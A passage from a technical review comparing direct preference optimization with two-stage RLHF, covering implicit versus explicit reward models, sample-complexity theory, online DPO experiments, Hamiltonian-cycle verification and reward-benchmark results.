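| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 39.3% |

On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model scores good responses above bad ones, the most striking result came from the Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, whose accuracy fell by 8% relative to the starting model under DPO and rose by 18% under AuxDPO. The study also tested two other DPO variants, IPO and DPOP. IPO beat AuxDPO in one of the twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and DPOP never did.

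The comparison leaves out two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to approximate, so the benchmarks cannot show whether AuxDPO's policies are close to RLHF's. AuxDPO also used more memory than DPO. On six of the eight GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model, it reserved about 81 GiB per GPU, while DPO reserved about 26 GiB.

### Whether billion-parameter models are misspecified

A real policy network cannot represent every reward function, because a single prompt has far more possible responses than the network has weights, even if it has billions. Misspecification is therefore possible, but this does not show that it does any damage, since a network that cannot represent most reward functions could still represent the ones people's preferences produce.

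The restriction probably seldom limits how well the network fits the training pairs, because the network has far more weights than there are responses to fit. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, so at most 680,000 responses, and the Llama model has about 8 billion trainable weights. Near the reference model, a small change in the weights changes each response's implicit reward according to that reward's gradient. If these gradients are linearly independent, which is possible when weights outnumber responses, some small change in the weights produces any desired set of reward differences on the training data. A fully trainable network of this size could then fit the comparisons as closely as an explicit reward model, and any harm from the restriction would have to appear in how the network generalizes to other responses.

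The same count makes it unclear why AuxDPO works on large models. If the gradients are linearly independent, only all-zero offsets satisfy its constraint exactly. The practical version avoids this by using a soft penalty, computed one batch at a time, and an extra term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. Its gains under full fine-tuning may therefore come partly from the offsets acting as a regularizer, apart from any correction of misspecification.

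Misspecification is a more convincing explanation when developers train only a small part of the network. Gopalan and colleagues varied the trainable share of the transformer blocks from 25% to 100%. On their smaller models, they also trained only the last block, or only a low-rank adapter (a pair of narrow matrices added to a frozen layer) inside it. Accuracy generally rose with the trainable share and levelled off beyond 75%. AuxDPO did much better than DPO in the two most restricted settings, as one would expect if DPO lacked the capacity to fit the preferences there. Similar restrictions occur in practice because developers often use low-rank adapters to save memory, although they usually add them to many layers instead of one. Kong et al. (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue more broadly that constraints introduced during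 training can obscure DPO's equivalence to RLHF.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that fitting DPO's implicit-reward objective well takes more model capacity than fitting an explicit reward model, and that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' view that the policy network is usually the first to lack enough capacity. However, these findings only compare capacity requirements, and a large enough network would be adequate for both objectives. The optimizer can also make fitting difficult, but the capacity results assume that optimization succeeds.

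The workshop paper itself points to such a cause. A language model computes a token's log-probability by subtracting from its raw score a term that depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary. This step, the log-softmax, ties every token's implicit reward to tens of thousands of other tokens, most of them very improbable, which according to the paper makes learning inefficient. The paper proposes using the raw scores instead and reports that this improves the implicit reward model. The change suits methods such as PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that uses an implicit reward model to score another policy's answers. It is less useful for DPO itself because, without the log-softmax, the scores no longer come from a probability distribution over responses, so the network that best fits the comparisons is no longer automatically the optimal policy for its own reward.

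## Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy

If a reward takes fewer comparisons to learn than the policy that is optimal for it, developers with limited data would do better to fit an explicit reward model first and compute the policy from it. This could be true even when both networks are large enough to represent their targets exactly, because they still have to learn from a finite number of comparisons.

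A reward may be easier to learn than a policy because a policy's early token probabilities have to account for everything that may follow, while an explicit reward model scores only the finished response.

### What token probabilities encode

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of a whole response by an exponential of its reward. Shi and colleagues restate this formula for single tokens:

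$$\pi^*(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})\,e^{q^*(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})/\beta}.$$

Here $q^*$ takes the place of the reward. For the last token of a response the two are equal. For an earlier token, $q^*$ depends on every way the reference model could continue:

$$q^*(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{>k}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

This is a soft version of the Q-function in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*. It averages over continuations with extra weight on the good ones, and the best continuations dominate more as $\beta$ gets smaller.

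Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question in two tokens. The first token names a method, A or B, and the second gives the answer. People care only about the answer, so a right answer has reward 2 and a wrong one has reward 0. The value of $\beta$ is 1. The reference model picks each method half the time. Its answer is right 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B.

The optimal policy has to account for the first token, which an explicit reward model can ignore. The value of $q^*$ is $\log(0.9e^2+0.1)=1.91$ for A and 0.49 for B, so the optimal policy picks A 80% of the time. A right answer has an implicit reward of 0.57 with either method, but the log-ratios that add up to it differ. They are 0.48 for the method and 0.09 for the answer with A, and −0.94 and 1.51 with B. If the reference model were equally reliable with both methods, the reward would stay the same but the optimal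 policy would choose between them evenly. DPO therefore has to learn a policy that depends on the reference model's behavior at each step as well as on people's preferences.

Swamy and colleagues point out that getting either a policy or a soft Q-function from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, but converting one into the other doesn't. A logarithm turns the policy's token probabilities into a soft Q-function (up to a constant at each step), and an exponential turns the Q-function back into probabilities. RLHF solves the reinforcement learning problem in its second stage, whereas DPO has to learn the solution from the comparisons themselves.

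### Error rates for linear models

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived error rates for both methods in a simplified setting. The explicit reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response. The policy's log-probability is a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, apart from normalization. Both networks can represent their targets, and both methods find the exact optimum of their losses on $n$ comparisons. The measure is how much true reward the final policy loses compared with the best possible policy, with no KL term. Apart from constants, logarithms and a contribution from the KL penalty, this loss is of order

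$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\;\text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\;\text{ for DPO}.$$

If both dimensions equal $d$, DPO has the worse rate until $n$ passes $d/\beta^2$ and the better rate after that. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.5$, the crossover is at 40,000 comparisons. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the loss from the KL penalty for both methods but increases DPO's estimation error. The best compromise for DPO is a $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which brings its loss to order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The two rates then differ only in the dimension, so a policy with 100 times as many features as the reward would need about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same loss.

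Nika and colleagues think the reward and policy dimensions could be similar when a response is a single choice, but that the reward dimension could be much smaller when a response is a sequence of choices. They also note that language models usually have more parameters than there are comparisons to train on. In their analysis this favours RLHF, although their DPO rate holds only when the number of comparisons, $n$, is large enough.

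Shi and colleagues observe that if responses are single choices and the reward and policy use the same features, both methods have the same optimal weights and need the same number of comparisons. The different rates at equal dimensions therefore probably come from the proofs rather than the methods. A real difference has to come from a larger policy or from the token-by-token structure of text.

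### A sparse reward and a dense policy

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which token-by-token structure alone makes the difference. Each response consists of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the true reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\,w^\top\psi(a) + \beta\,e_1^\top\psi(a,b),$$

where $\psi$ turns one or two tokens into a list of $d$ features. The weights $w$ are sparse, which means that only $k$ of the $d$ entries differ from zero. The learner already knows the second term, which picks out a single feature, and has to estimate only the weights on the first token.

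For an explicit reward model, those weights are $w$, which has only a few nonzero entries. For a policy, they must also account for the soft value of the tokens that may follow $a$. That value depends on the reference model, and in this construction it makes all $d$ weights nonzero, so the policy learner has more to estimate.

The error is the squared error in reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. A reward learner that searches for the best set of $k$ features reaches an error of order $k\log d/n$. A more practical learner, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights to push most of them to zero, reaches order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO reaches order $d/n$, and no other estimator of the policy's weights can improve on that order once $n$ is at least about $d^2$.

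With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, and constants ignored, the rates are:

| Comparisons | Reward, best set of features | Reward, penalized weights | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0092 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 1.09 million | 0.000085 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| 100 million | 0.0000009 | 0.00096 | 0.0001 |

The error bounds in the last two columns are equal at $n=d^2/(k\log d)$, or about 1.09 million comparisons. The penalized reward learner has the smaller bound when there is less data than this, and DPO has the smaller bound when there is more.

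However, the lower bound on DPO's error applies only with at least about $d^2$ comparisons, or 100 million. With fewer, $d/n is only an upper bound, so DPO might do better. The crossing always comes before $d^2$, so the theorem never proves a gap between DPO and the penalized learner. It does prove a gap between DPO and the learner that searches for the best set of features, whose error is about 100 times smaller than DPO's at 100 million comparisons. That learner's final policy also provably has a higher true value than DPO's between roughly 100 million and 10 billion comparisons. But an exhaustive search is infeasible because there are about $10^{33}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000.

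Both reward learners are also designed to favor sparse weights, unlike ordinary reward-model training. A plain maximum likelihood fit of all $d$ weights would have an error of order $d/n$, the same as DPO's. The advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yao et al., in which effective reward models on frozen features had between 4.2% and 7.5% nonzero weights. With 10,000 features, $k$ would be between 420 and 750, and the 100-fold advantage would shrink to between 1.4- and 2.6-fold.

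A test on real networks still favoured explicit rewards. Shi and colleagues trained the fine-tuned GPT-2-Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model, with separate experiments for the labels "better" and "safer". Both methods used the same training settings and reached at least 85% accuracy on the training pairs in every experiment. As the number of samples fell, explicit reward learning outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both labels. This supports the general claim about small datasets, but the theorem's estimators did not produce the result, because the explicit reward model they describe is an ordinary one that does not search for sparse weights.

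### The same data, checkpoint and loss

Methods that train a separate reward model usually do better than DPO, and Swamy and colleagues looked for the reason in how ordinary neural networks are trained. They find the result puzzling because a reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from its training comparisons and the checkpoint it started from. Having it label fresh responses cannot create new information, and the extra step of training a reward model can only lose some.

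According to the equivalence theorem, if the two kinds of reward can express the same functions and the policy network can represent the resulting optimum, the second stage of RLHF produces the same policy as DPO.

To see where practice departs from this, Swamy and colleagues trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize forum posts. They fine-tuned each model on 117,000 example summaries, then used that checkpoint to train both a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on the same set of roughly 93,000 human comparisons.

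For the second stage they used DPO's loss again instead of PPO, so that a change of optimizer could not explain the results. A starting policy wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new preference pair. This is online DPO, except that they sampled all the summaries in one batch before training. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The win rates below come from three training runs each:

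| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat one pass of ordinary DPO by between 4.5 and 9.6 points. Extra training does not explain the gap, since online DPO from the fine-tuned model took the same number of gradient steps as DPO. In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, and the gap between these two methods stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, compared with about 6 in the table.

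They also checked whether online DPO had only learned to score well with GPT-4o as the judge. They scored each policy without the judge, based on how well it fit the preference data and how far it had moved from the reference model. Adding a round of online DPO to the DPO policy improved this score as well.

### Three ways to score a summary

The explicit reward model also predicted human choices better than the implicit one. Swamy and colleagues compared it with DPO's log-ratio and with an intermediate version, the policy's log-probability without a reference model. They call the explicit model "global" because it scores the whole response at once, and the intermediate version "local" because it adds up scores for single tokens. The table gives their likelihoods on held-out comparisons, where a model with no idea which summary people prefer would get 0.5:

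| Reward | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit (global) | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Log-probability without a reference model (local) | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO log-ratio | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Likelihood depends on the size of the reward differences as well as their direction, so these figures are not ranking accuracies. A DPO model that ranked every pair correctly but by tiny margins would still score close to 0.5. The explicit model's learning rate was ten times DPO's and its batches were half as large, so DPO's likelihood may be low partly because training changed the model less.

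Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of responses. A policy writes N responses, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N rose to 25, the win rates of the chosen summaries followed the same order as the table. The explicit reward did best and the DPO log-ratio worst, whether the summaries came from the fine-tuned model or the DPO policy. Still, choosing among the DPO policy's summaries with its own implicit reward was better than choosing at random.

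### Explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues considered several existing explanations for the advantage of online training, including that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. They objected that the reward model, not a person, labels these samples, so the samples contain no new information about preferences. But even without new information, fresh samples could help learning by directing a limited amount of training toward the current policy's mistakes.

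Another explanation is that DPO poorly controls how far the policy moves from the reference model on responses outside its data, the coverage problem that Song and colleagues analyzed. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but note that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap in earlier work. Their own experiments also used the same form of regularization throughout.

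They tested two further ideas. The first was that extra samples make optimization easier, in which case even redundant ones should help. They nearly tripled the training set for online DPO by adding posts from the fine-tuning data, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

The other idea was that explicit reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons cover summaries from many different policies, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with a narrower set, in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose between them. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO on this set reached a win rate of 56.8%, and a round of online DPO from there raised it to 65.2%, so the reward model still helped when the data was narrow.

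One result from the same experiment fits their account less well. Online DPO from the fine-tuned model reached only 58.8%, leading DPO by 2 points instead of 6.4. They consider this unsurprising, because both methods train on the fine-tuned model's own summaries and only the labels differ. But the smaller lead suggests that part of the original lead came from whose summaries the policy trained on. It is unclear how much, because the experiment also changed the labeller to the model that served as judge.

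Swamy and colleagues think the idea that explicit rewards generalize better to unfamiliar responses is incomplete, because the explicit model also did better on familiar ones.

### Simple verifiers and complicated generators

The explanation they favour starts from the *generation–verification gap*, meaning that for many tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing a good one. To learn a reward for solving a maze, for example, a learner only has to see that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing walls. To learn the optimal policy directly, it needs comparisons that show the right direction at every position.

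This alone doesn't explain the experiments, because the explicit reward model and the policy were the same size and could express similar functions. Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both. Under this assumption, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and the second stage returns a policy that is optimal for that reward. DPO has no such restriction and may learn any policy that fits the data, including many that aren't optimal for any simple reward.

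Swamy and colleagues prove that if the policy network can represent the optimal policy for every reward in some simple set, then RLHF with a reward from that set gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly while considering only those optimal policies. DPO could therefore match RLHF if its search were limited to those policies, but they know of no practical way to do this other than learning the reward first.

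The sparse two-token task fits this pattern. In this task, a simple function is one with few nonzero weights, and the estimator favours simple functions, as Swamy and colleagues say neural network training does. Their equivalence theorem still holds because it compares the best fits over two identical sets of functions, while this explanation depends on training favouring some functions in the set over others.

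One experiment varied the size of the explicit reward model to test whether summaries are easier to judge than to write. Reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at picking summaries from either a 1.4- or a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, but larger policies wrote better summaries. This suggests that even the smallest reward model had enough capacity to judge summaries, but it doesn't directly show how many comparisons it takes to learn each task.

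The explanation needs a further assumption to account for the constant gap of 10 to 12 points. If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear with unlimited data, so one might expect it to narrow as the dataset grows. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns more complicated rewards as data increase, each still simpler than its optimal policy, and that the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy. That is possible, but it makes the explanation harder to test by varying the amount of data.

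### Two tasks in which the gap disappears

A better test uses tasks where judging should be no easier than generating. Online DPO should lose its advantage on such tasks. Swamy and colleagues tried two of them.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries. If a summary were a single token, the soft Q-function and the reward would be identical, and with two words they should still be close. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs, and also wrote the reference summaries for the evaluation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 6.3% after fine-tuning to 21.9% with DPO. Starting from that policy, online DPO added only 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

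The other task kept the usual length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words in a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the reference. A reward model would need the reference text to score a summary exactly, and a policy with that text could copy it, so judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. DPO reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.354, compared with 0.352 after an extra round of online DPO and 0.358 after a second pass of ordinary DPO.

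Both results match the prediction, but other explanations could account for them. Two-word summaries leave far fewer possible responses, so a fixed dataset covers more of them and leaves fewer on which DPO can go wrong. With ROUGE-L, the labels depend on a text hidden from the reward model. If that makes the reward model poor, online DPO would have little to learn from it, regardless of why online DPO usually does better. The tests would be more convincing if they had changed how hard summaries are to judge without also changing the response length or how well a reward model can predict the labels.

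### Verifying without generating

Razin and colleagues challenge the related argument that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately because the network has to learn to generate good answers as well as recognize them, and generating them may be harder.

Their theorem shows that a good implicit reward does not require a good generator. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct response scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. To build an implicit reward with this property, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale. The log-ratio is now the same for all correct responses and lower by $\delta/\beta$ for all incorrect ones, so the ranking is perfect. Yet the total probability of a correct response has risen by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$:

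$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\;\le\;e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the new policy gives one about once in 45 million. This policy can distinguish right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it will almost never produce a right one. Razin and colleagues also state that if the reference model's chance of success falls faster than any polynomial as prompts get longer, the chance for a policy that verifies perfectly can do so too.

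The soft Q-function helps explain how this is possible. If the reference model finishes a partial response correctly with probability $p$, the soft Q-value $q^*$ of that partial response is $\beta\log(1+(e^{\delta/\beta}-1)p)$. With the same $\delta$ and $\beta$, this is about 0.00002 when $p$ is one in 100 million, 0.54 when $p$ is 1%, and 1 when success is certain. While a correct ending is very unlikely, the policy has almost nothing to learn about which token to choose. Most of the judging can happen at the last tokens, where the response is nearly complete and the task is similar to an explicit reward model's. So a problem can be extremely hard to solve and still have a fairly simple soft Q-function.

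Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every graph. Each prompt described a graph with at least one such cycle, and each response listed the vertices in some order. Only the preferred response in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on the same pairs, starting from Pythia-1B.

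| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.008. The implicit reward did slightly better at ranking, but its policy generated no correct cycles for any graph in the training or test set.

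This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can verify, but not the claim that policies need more data. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not how many comparisons training needs to find it. The experiment offers some evidence on that question, because both models learned from the same pairs and the explicit one had no advantage on a task with a large generation–verification gap. But both scored close to 100%, so they may have had more data than either needed. Training on progressively fewer graphs would show whether the implicit reward's accuracy drops first.

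The experiment also measures only ranking accuracy, whereas Swamy and colleagues care mainly about the quality of the final policy. Although the implicit reward ranks almost perfectly in this experiment, the policy is useless for finding cycles. RLHF might not do better, because if the reference model almost never finds a cycle, the optimal policy for a moderate reward and KL penalty rarely finds one either, and PPO would have almost no successes to reinforce.

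The reply does weaken one part of Swamy and colleagues' case. They explained the lower likelihood of token-based rewards on held-out summaries by saying that these models have to learn something as complicated as a generator. The Hamiltonian-cycle result shows that an implicit reward need not do worse for this reason, even when generating is much harder than judging. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the usual deficit to implicit rewards' greater sensitivity to the exact tokens in a response.

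## How implicit and explicit rewards judge unseen responses

Sensitivity to exact tokens matters most when a reward model has to generalize to text outside its training pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit rewards generalize less well than explicit ones, even when both perform equally well on familiar data.

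They started from three language models and three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and Chatbot Arena, in which users chose between two models' answers. For each combination, they trained both kinds of reward model and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table gives ranking accuracies, averaged over the three training sets:

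| Language model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On familiar data, the explicit model did better in only 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, it did better in over 90%, and the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average and 7 at most. Most of the loss from changing datasets was common to both kinds of reward, though, since the explicit models lost about 10 points overall and the implicit ones about 13.

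The deficit also depended on the training data. When Gemma-2B was trained on Arena, the implicit reward was about a point better than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another general chat dataset. When the same model was trained on the Anthropic dialogues, the implicit reward was about 5 points worse on both Nectar and Arena.

Since these datasets differ in both prompts and responses, Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write the answers and GPT-4 label them. The explicit reward did better in both tests. But the implicit reward's lower accuracy on news articles need not mean that a DPO policy writes worse summaries of them. Rafailov and colleagues also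 trained policies on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred their DPO policy's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for their PPO policy.

Lin and colleagues did find an effect on the final policy when a reward model labels new training data. They used iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that works in a few large rounds. Gemma-2B, already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, wrote eight responses to each of a new set of prompts. A reward model picked the best and the worst, and these became the pairs for the next round. The results are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with a correction for length:

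| Source of labels | Before DPO | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with explicit rewards and 1.0 with implicit ones. These figures come from one small model and are reported without a margin of error, but they point in the same direction as Swamy and colleagues' best-of-N results for summaries.

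### DPO models on reward benchmarks

Public leaderboards cover many more models but control for fewer differences between them. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 models on prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). Models trained as reward models took the first seven places, with scores from 78.7% to 89.0%. The best DPO model, StableLM 2 12B, came eighth with 77.4%.

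The DPO models did especially badly on a fifth group of questions, which came from older preference datasets. The seven leaders scored 71% to 75% on this group, while the DPO models in the top 20 scored 48% to 56%, which is close to chance. This group counts half as much as each of the others in the total score. Without it, StableLM's average would be 81.0%, enough for sixth place.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the form of the reward. Lin and colleagues point out that such benchmarks don't control what the models trained on, and an explicit reward model trained on the same older datasets would have an advantage. In their own comparison on RewardBench, with Gemma-2B and matched training data, the explicit reward scored higher than the implicit one after training on UltraFeedback (69.4% against 63.8%) and on the Anthropic dialogues (68.5% against 61.6%). The implicit reward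 scored higher after training on Arena (60.1% against 56.3%).

*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*. Most of its questions have one good response and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so random guessing would pick the good one a quarter of the time. DPO training lowered the accuracy of Gopalan and colleagues' small Qwen model on this benchmark.

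A later benchmark includes a closer match between the two kinds of reward. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, collected 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, for example in formality or technical detail, and wrote prompts that each suit only one of the four. They tested an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the Tülu 3 family, both built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Correct pairs | Best of four found |
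|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, explicit reward | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

They also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether a model still ranked the four responses in the same order. The two DPO models in the study did so 56% and 59% of the time, about as often as the best explicit models. Sensitivity to prompt wording therefore doesn't seem to be what makes implicit rewards less accurate.

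Contrary to the other benchmarks, *RM-Bench* (2024) found that DPO models did better than their explicit counterparts. It compared nearly 40 reward models on pairs of responses with subtle differences in content and on their resistance to differences in style. Any explanation of the gap has to allow for cases where it disappears or reverses.

### Following one gradient step

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues examine how training on one pair changes the score of a response outside the training data. To keep the formulas simple, they assume that the hidden states stay fixed and training changes only the last layer, which is the vector $u$ in the explicit model and the unembedding matrix in the policy.

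Take a training pair with prompt $x$, preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, and a new response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. One gradient step on the pair changes the explicit reward of the new response by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $h_{x,y}$ is still the hidden state at the end of the response. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The factor $g=\sigma(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w))$ is the same kind of weight as in the DPO gradient.

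The new response's reward increases if its hidden state aligns better with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. The response's tokens affect the reward only through the hidden state. Since hidden states largely reflect meaning, the reward for a paraphrase of the preferred response should increase too, even if the two share no words.

For the implicit reward, the same step gives, apart from terms of order $\eta^2$,

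$$\Delta\hat r(x',y') \approx \eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,m}\rho_{k,m}(y_w)\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},h_{x,y_{w,<m}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,m}\rho_{k,m}(y_l)\big\langle h_{x',y'_{<k}},h_{x,y_{l,<m}}\big\rangle\Big].$$

The index $k$ runs over the tokens of the new response and $m$ over those of the training response. Each inner product compares the hidden state just before token $k$ of the new response with the one just before token $m$ of the training response. The weight $g$ now uses implicit rewards. The important difference is the coefficient $\rho$. If $v$ stands for either training response, it is

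$$\rho_{k,m}(v)=\mathbb{1}[y'_k=v_m]-\pi_\theta(y'_k\mid x,v_{<m})-\pi_\theta(v_m\mid x',y'_{<k})+\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(t\mid x',y'_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t\mid x,v_{<m}).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The next two terms subtract the policy's probability for each token at the other token's position. The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary and measures how much the policy's predictions at the two positions agree.

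If the training response was the preferred one, similar hidden states raise the new response's reward when the two tokens match, because $\rho$ is then positive. When the tokens differ, $\rho$ can be negative, and similar hidden states then lower the reward. A negative $\rho$ is most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, which is often true of synonyms.

For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the policy can answer with one of four words. In the training pair, "yes" is the preferred answer and "no" is the rejected one. Suppose also that the explicit model's hidden state after each answer consists of two numbers, the first of which reflects agreement.

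| Answer | Probability before the step | Hidden state | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | 0.4 | (1, 0) | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| sure | 0.3 | (0.9, 0.3) | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| no (rejected) | 0.2 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| never | 0.1 | (−0.9, 0.3) | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The explicit changes are in units of $\eta g$. The implicit ones are in units of $\eta g\beta^2$ times the squared length of the hidden state after the prompt, so only the pattern within each column is comparable.

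The explicit reward moves "sure" up with "yes" and "never" down with "no". The policy's step, by contrast, raises the raw score of "yes", lowers that of "no", and leaves the other two alone. Probabilities must add up to 1, and "yes" gains more than "no" gives up, so "sure" and "never" both become less likely by the same proportion. A paraphrase of the preferred answer has lost reward, and the step has taught the implicit reward nothing about whether "sure" is better than "never". (Likelihood displacement is a different effect, in which the preferred response itself becomes less likely.)

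### Responses made of new tokens

Razin and colleagues extend this result from one step to a whole training run. Their theorem's main assumptions are that hidden states stay fixed, every response is a single token, and both kinds of reward model can rank all the training pairs correctly. It also assumes that the learning rate is small enough and that the reference model is the policy at the start of training. The responses in the test pairs are all tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

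Under these conditions, gradient descent brings both training losses to zero, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout. The proof is short. The training loss depends only on the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to tokens in the training responses, so all other rows keep their starting values. Write $U_a(s)$ for the row of token $a$ after $s$ steps. For two new tokens $a$ and $b$,

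$$\hat r(x,a)-\hat r(x,b)=\beta\big\langle U_a(s)-U_b(s),h_x\big\rangle-\beta\big\langle U_a(0)-U_b(0),h_x\big\rangle=0.$$

Every test pair is a tie, and a tie counts as half correct. Better hidden states would not help.

The explicit model can do better because it has one vector $u$ for all responses. During training, the direction of $u$ approaches that of

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big\langle u,h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle\ge 1\ \text{ for every training pair}.$$

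The max-margin separator $u^*$ is the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses by the widest gap. After enough training steps, the explicit model correctly ranks at least all the test pairs that $u^*$ ranks correctly. That could be every pair or very few, depending on how well the hidden states capture what people prefer.

The assumption of fixed hidden states matters because ordinary training also changes the hidden state after the prompt. If "yes" and "sure" have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, a change to that hidden state that favours one will tend to favour the other, so the implicit reward can generalize in a way the theorem rules out. Razin and colleagues note that full training adds terms to their formulas that depend on the network's architecture, and they rely on experiments to show that these terms don't cancel the effect.

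The test pairs are also an extreme case, since real responses mostly reuse common tokens. Razin and colleagues cite a result by Im and Li for the opposite extreme, which shows that under similar assumptions, implicit rewards can generalize well when the prompts are new but the responses are the same as in training. The Hamiltonian-cycle test resembled this case because its new responses rearranged vertex numbers that had all appeared in training.

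### Agreement in other words

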